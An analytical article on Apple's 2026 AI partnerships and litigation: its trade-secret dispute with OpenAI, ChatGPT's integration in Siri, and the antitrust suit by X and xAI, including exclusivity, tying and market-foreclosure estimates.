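Accounts differ on why OpenAI didn't get this work. Cook said in February that Apple chose Google because its technology offered "the most capable foundation". Someone close to OpenAI told the Financial Times in January that OpenAI had made "a conscious decision" the previous autumn not to supply Apple's custom models, and was concentrating on its own devices. In May, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that another reason was that OpenAI felt burned by the first deal.

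Daring Fireball found the May explanation hard to believe because OpenAI's side had offered it only months after the Google announcement. That objection is partly weakened because OpenAI's side had already claimed in January, within days or weeks of the announcement, that it had walked away. But the January claim also came after Google had won the work, and the reason given then was different from the one given in May. Apple had earlier considered a broader arrangement with OpenAI, so each company may have had its own reasons for not going further.

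### The trade-secret suit

OpenAI's move into devices had strained relations for some time. In 2025 it bought io Products, a startup co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive. It also recruited heavily from Apple's hardware teams, offering stock packages worth millions of dollars more than Apple's.

Apple sued on 10 July 2026 in federal court in San Jose, California. The defendants include OpenAI, io Products, the engineer Chang Liu and OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan, who had spent 24 years at Apple. Apple alleges that former employees took secrets about its hardware and used them to help develop OpenAI's devices. OpenAI answered that it has "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" and that Apple is trying to stop people from leaving for a competitor, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). At a hearing on 14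 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. Two days later he approved an agreement that made an injunction unnecessary. The defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held it. The agreement does not decide whether anyone took trade secrets, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

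OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It alleges that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft (CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*, 2026). It also accuses Apple of taking OpenAI's secrets and targeting suppliers that work with both companies (AppleInsider, *OpenAI counter-sues Apple over trade secret theft*, 2026). The trial is due in July 2027.

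### ChatGPT in iOS 27

Through all of this, Apple kept ChatGPT in Siri and as a writing aid. The menu in the new Siri app makes ChatGPT more visible than before. On the Mac, however, Siri no longer suggests ChatGPT unprompted, so OpenAI has lost a way to reach people who weren't thinking of ChatGPT.

Siri AI launched as a beta in English only, and in late September Apple had no release date for it on iPhones in the European Union, which Apple blamed on EU competition rules, according to 华侨网. iPhone owners there presumably still have the older Siri with its ChatGPT integration.

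Apple had planned to give other chatbots similar access. Bloomberg reported in May that Apple was testing Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini with a system called Extensions, which would let people install chatbots from the App Store and use them in Siri or to produce text and images. Bloomberg expected Extensions to arrive in iOS 27.

InternetUA reported on 25 September that the released versions of iOS 27 and macOS 27 contain code that would let Siri work with other AI models, and might let another company's model replace the one that Siri uses on its servers. Apple was not yet offering this to users as a finished feature, and no available report shows that it had by early December. People who prefer Claude, Gemini or Grok can install those apps, but they can't choose them inside Siri as they can ChatGPT.

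## Whether the deal shut out rivals: the case brought by Musk's companies

On 11 August 2025 Elon Musk accused Apple of making it "impossible for any AI company besides OpenAI to reach #1" in the App Store. In the same post on X, his social network, he called this an antitrust violation and said xAI, his AI company, would sue. ChatGPT was then the top free iPhone app in the United States, and xAI's chatbot, Grok, was fifth. Musk also asked why Apple had left X and Grok out of the App Store's "Must Have" section.

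Apple replied that the App Store is "designed to be fair and free of bias" and that it features thousands of apps through charts, algorithms and expert selections. Altman called Musk's accusation "a remarkable claim", given allegations that Musk manipulates X to favour his own companies, but did not address how Apple ranks apps.

Taken literally, the accusation was false. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reached first place in the United States in January 2025, and the AI search app Perplexity did so in India that July. Both did this after Apple's deal with OpenAI, as X users pointed out in a note attached to Musk's post. Google's Gemini reached first place in the United States in September. Musk's complaint about "Must Have" is harder to dismiss, because Apple's editors choose those apps and their recommendations bring downloads. But Grok's absence doesn't show that the editors left it out to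 help OpenAI.

### What Musk's companies alleged

On 25 August, X Corp., which runs the social network, and xAI filed a 61-page complaint against Apple and OpenAI in the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. The complaint still included the App Store accusation, but its main subject was now the ChatGPT extension in Siri.

Musk's companies alleged that Apple has 65% of the US smartphone market and that AI threatens that position. They argued that if people can do most things through a chatbot or a "super app", which combines messaging, payments and other services, they have less reason to pay for an iPhone. Apple, they claimed, teamed up with OpenAI, which makes the leading chatbot, to hold back OpenAI's rivals that might make its phones less important.

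The 65% figure is plausible, and the Justice Department used a similar one in its 2024 monopoly suit against Apple. The alleged motive is more doubtful. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in May 2025 that people might not need an iPhone in ten years, so Apple did see AI as a threat. But helping ChatGPT is an odd defence against it, since ChatGPT works on any brand of phone and OpenAI was planning its own devices.

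The complaint put OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at more than 80%. A share that large usually supports a claim of monopoly power, though the figure depends on what counts as a chatbot and whether one counts users, visits or questions. ChatGPT was already far ahead before it appeared in Siri, so Musk's companies had to show that the deal helped OpenAI keep its lead.

The companies next argued that ChatGPT is the only chatbot built into the iPhone. They said xAI had asked Apple to integrate Grok as well, and Apple had refused. They argued that, as a result, rival chatbot makers lost users and the questions those users would have asked, which made it harder for them to improve their products and win customers. Consumers, they said, ended up with less choice and less innovation.

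Apple and OpenAI answered that the deal is not exclusive, does not shut out competition and has not injured X or xAI, Mealey's reported in *Judge Wants Jurisdiction Briefing In Apple-ChatGPT Integration Antitrust Suit* (2025). They added that people can still reach other chatbots through apps and browsers, and that Apple may lawfully choose a first partner, according to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Musk's X/xAI Antitrust Case Against Apple and OpenAI Proceed*.

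US law favors Apple on the refusal itself. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that, with narrow exceptions, even a monopolist is free to choose whom it deals with. Apple's refusal of Grok therefore matters mainly as evidence of what it had agreed with OpenAI. The refusal supports the case if Apple turned xAI down because of a promise to OpenAI, but it proves little if the reason was Grok's quality, safety or cost.

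The main claims rely on the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust law. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids monopolising a market or attempting or conspiring to do so. Musk's companies added claims under Texas law. They sought damages and a permanent injunction against the conduct. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that they wanted billions of dollars in damages. Courts triple the damages in successful federal antitrust suits.

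### Exclusive by contract or exclusive in practice

The available evidence is against contractual exclusivity, meaning a term that forbids one party to deal with the other's competitors. According to the court papers that InternetUA described, OpenAI asked for two years of exclusivity and Apple refused. From the start, Apple also talked publicly about adding other models. In May 2026 an OpenAI executive who was angry with Apple still accepted that the partnership was never meant to be exclusive. OpenAI had a legal interest in saying so, but its failed request is good evidence because it shows that the two companies discussed exclusivity and Apple rejected it.

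The request also helps Musk's companies a little. OpenAI evidently thought that being the only chatbot in Siri was worth bargaining for.

ChatGPT's position in Siri can fairly be described as de facto exclusivity, meaning that only one supplier is used although no contract term requires it. ChatGPT was added to Siri in December 2024, and in early December 2026 it was still the only chatbot that users could select. OpenAI had asked for exclusivity, but the contract did not include it.

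A court would want to know why Apple had not added other chatbots sooner. Apple might have needed the time to build a system for several chatbots, or it might have had an informal understanding with OpenAI. Financial terms can also make a partner reluctant to add competitors, but Apple reportedly received no large payment that it would lose by adding Grok. Apple's tests of Claude and Gemini in Siri also suggest that it felt free to add them.

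An arrangement can exclude competitors while leaving users free to choose, as the Google search case shows. Google paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these deals helped Google maintain an illegal monopoly because few people switched to another search engine, even though anyone could. He found that the deals covered about half of US searches.

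That ruling weakens the argument that Grok's availability as an app is enough to show that the deal didn't shut out rivals. But Google benefited from users' tendency to leave settings unchanged, which is a disadvantage for ChatGPT in Siri because users have to turn it on.

European law does not settle which companies may have access to Siri either. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants, but regulators had not designated any for regulation by September 2026, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026).

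### Is ChatGPT tied to the iPhone?

Tying means selling one product only if the buyer also buys a second one, or agrees not to buy it elsewhere. A printer maker would do this if it sold printers only to customers who promised to buy its ink. The danger is that a company with power over the first product can use that power to take over the market for the second.

The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) described the theory in the Texas case as a "system-level tie" between Siri's chatbot capabilities and ChatGPT. An iPhone buyer who wants a chatbot inside Siri has to accept ChatGPT. Someone who prefers Grok must leave Siri and open another app, and Grok can't become a built-in option unless Apple cooperates.

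Apple doesn't make anyone use ChatGPT, which weakens the case. The extension costs nothing extra and is off by default, and iPhone owners can use Grok instead, or both. Musk's companies would have to persuade a jury that being inside Siri is so valuable that an app is no real substitute. That is hard to argue when the extension gets little use and the rebuilt Siri needs ChatGPT less often.

### How much of the market could the deal close off?

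Foreclosure is the share of a market that an arrangement puts out of competitors' reach. In the 2001 Microsoft case, a federal appeals court wrote that a plaintiff attacking an exclusive contract under Section 1 usually has to show foreclosure of roughly 40% or 50%. The same court held that blocking competitors' most efficient ways of reaching customers was enough for a claim of monopolisation, even if Microsoft had not shut them out completely.

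The complaint's figures give a rough estimate of the share of chatbot questions that the deal forecloses to rivals. Suppose Americans use chatbots only on smartphones, and the average iPhone owner asks as many questions as the average owner of another smartphone. If Apple has 65% of the smartphone market, iPhone owners ask 65% of the questions. The deal directly affects only questions asked through Siri, so the foreclosed share is 65% multiplied by the fraction of iPhone owners' chatbot questions that go through Siri.

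The second column of results accounts for people who would have picked ChatGPT anyway. If OpenAI has 80% of the market, and Siri users free to choose would split in the same proportions, only a fifth of the Siri questions would have gone to a competitor.

| Share of iPhone owners' chatbot questions that go to ChatGPT through Siri | Share of all chatbot questions foreclosed | Share of all chatbot questions that competitors actually lose |
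|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 13% |
| 62% | 40% | 8% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

To reach the 40% mark, about 62% of iPhone owners' chatbot questions would have to go through Siri. The real fraction is probably far lower. Apple customers reportedly much prefer the ChatGPT app, and questions asked there don't count as foreclosed, because the user could just as easily have installed Grok. Many iPhones also can't run Apple Intelligence, and people use chatbots on computers too, where Macs have the extension but Windows PCs don't.

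Musk's companies can reasonably reply that actual use measures how well Apple and OpenAI built the feature, and that competitors lost the chance to build a better one. If Apple had let several chatbots compete inside Siri, more people might have used them there. On that view, the right measure is the number of questions people ask Siri that a chatbot could have answered, which would be much larger. But a jury would then have to estimate use of a product that never existed. The reply also doesn't explain why xAI couldn't win those users with its own app, as DeepSeek and Gemini did when they reached the top of the App Store.

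### The data advantage

Musk's companies also argued that Siri gives OpenAI a supply of questions that no competitor can get. AI companies can use people's conversations to improve their models, and a better model attracts more users, who supply more conversations. A company shut out of this cycle could fall further behind.

The ban on training with account-free requests greatly weakens this argument, because OpenAI can train only on requests from people who have signed in and allow training. If 100 requests came through Siri, 30 of them from people who had signed in, and half of those people allowed training, OpenAI could train on about 15. The real proportions are not public.

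OpenAI could still benefit if people who try ChatGPT in Siri get used to it and install the app, where OpenAI's ordinary policies cover everything they type. However, OpenAI cut its forecast of new users early on, which suggests that this happened much less than planned.

### From Fort Worth in 2025 to the settlement with Apple

The case went to Judge Mark Pittman in Fort Worth, where none of the companies has its headquarters. He told them that they ought to move there if they liked litigating in the city so much, according to Brewer (2025), in *Fed. Judge Keeps X's Suit Against Apple, OpenAI In Texas*. He still kept the case on 16 October 2025. He put it on the four-week trial docket beginning 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025).

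On 13 November 2025 Pittman refused to dismiss the suit. In a brief order, he cautioned that this was not a judgment on the merits, CTV News reported. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Pittman thought the defendants' arguments were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts.

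On 5 January 2026, X and xAI filed a motion to compel discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial. OpenAI objected, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas heard the motion on 21 January, according to its *Order* (2026). On 2 February, OpenAI (2026) filed its own motion against Musk's companies, asking the court to compel discovery and order an "appropriate remedy".

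On 14 September 2026 Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple after reaching a settlement, but kept those against OpenAI. Neither Apple nor Musk's companies disclosed the terms. Pittman demanded an explanation instead of simply approving the settlement, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026).

OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the settlement. It argued that the terms might undermine the allegations it still faced, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. This was a reasonable argument because if Apple had promised to put Grok in Siri, for example, OpenAI could have told the jury that its own contract didn't prevent this.

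Money may have been another reason. Under US antitrust law, each member of a conspiracy can be liable for all the damages, and a defendant that loses at trial can't make the others contribute. A court deducts earlier settlements from the damages, so the amount Apple paid, if any, could affect what OpenAI might owe.

Judge Pittman ordered Apple and Musk's companies to give him a copy of their settlement to read in private, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court refused to show it to OpenAI, ruling that it was not relevant to the remaining case. The court had refused by 18 September, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). The ruling makes it less likely that Apple admitted to an exclusive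 deal or agreed to major changes in Siri, but it doesn't rule out either.

### The remaining case against OpenAI

Apple's exit does not end the conspiracy claim, because a plaintiff can sue one party to an alleged agreement without the other. But it makes the trial unusual, because OpenAI must defend a product that Apple designed and a jury will have to judge Apple's motives even though Apple is no longer a defendant. OpenAI can point out that it considered suing Apple over the same integration. That dispute is hard to reconcile with the claim that two monopolists were working together, though partners in an unlawful agreement can also fall out.

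A jury in Fort Worth is now due to hear the case in March 2027, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported on 26 November 2026, citing Reuters. The trial did not take place in October. The report gives no reason for the delay and mentions no ruling on OpenAI's request for judgment without a trial.

OpenAI has chosen Gary Bornstein of Cravath, Swaine & Moore to lead its defence. He also leads the case against Apple over the App Store for Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. John Hughes of Bartlit Beck will lead for Musk's companies. In May 2026, a California jury rejected Musk's separate suit against OpenAI over its move away from its founding mission (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).
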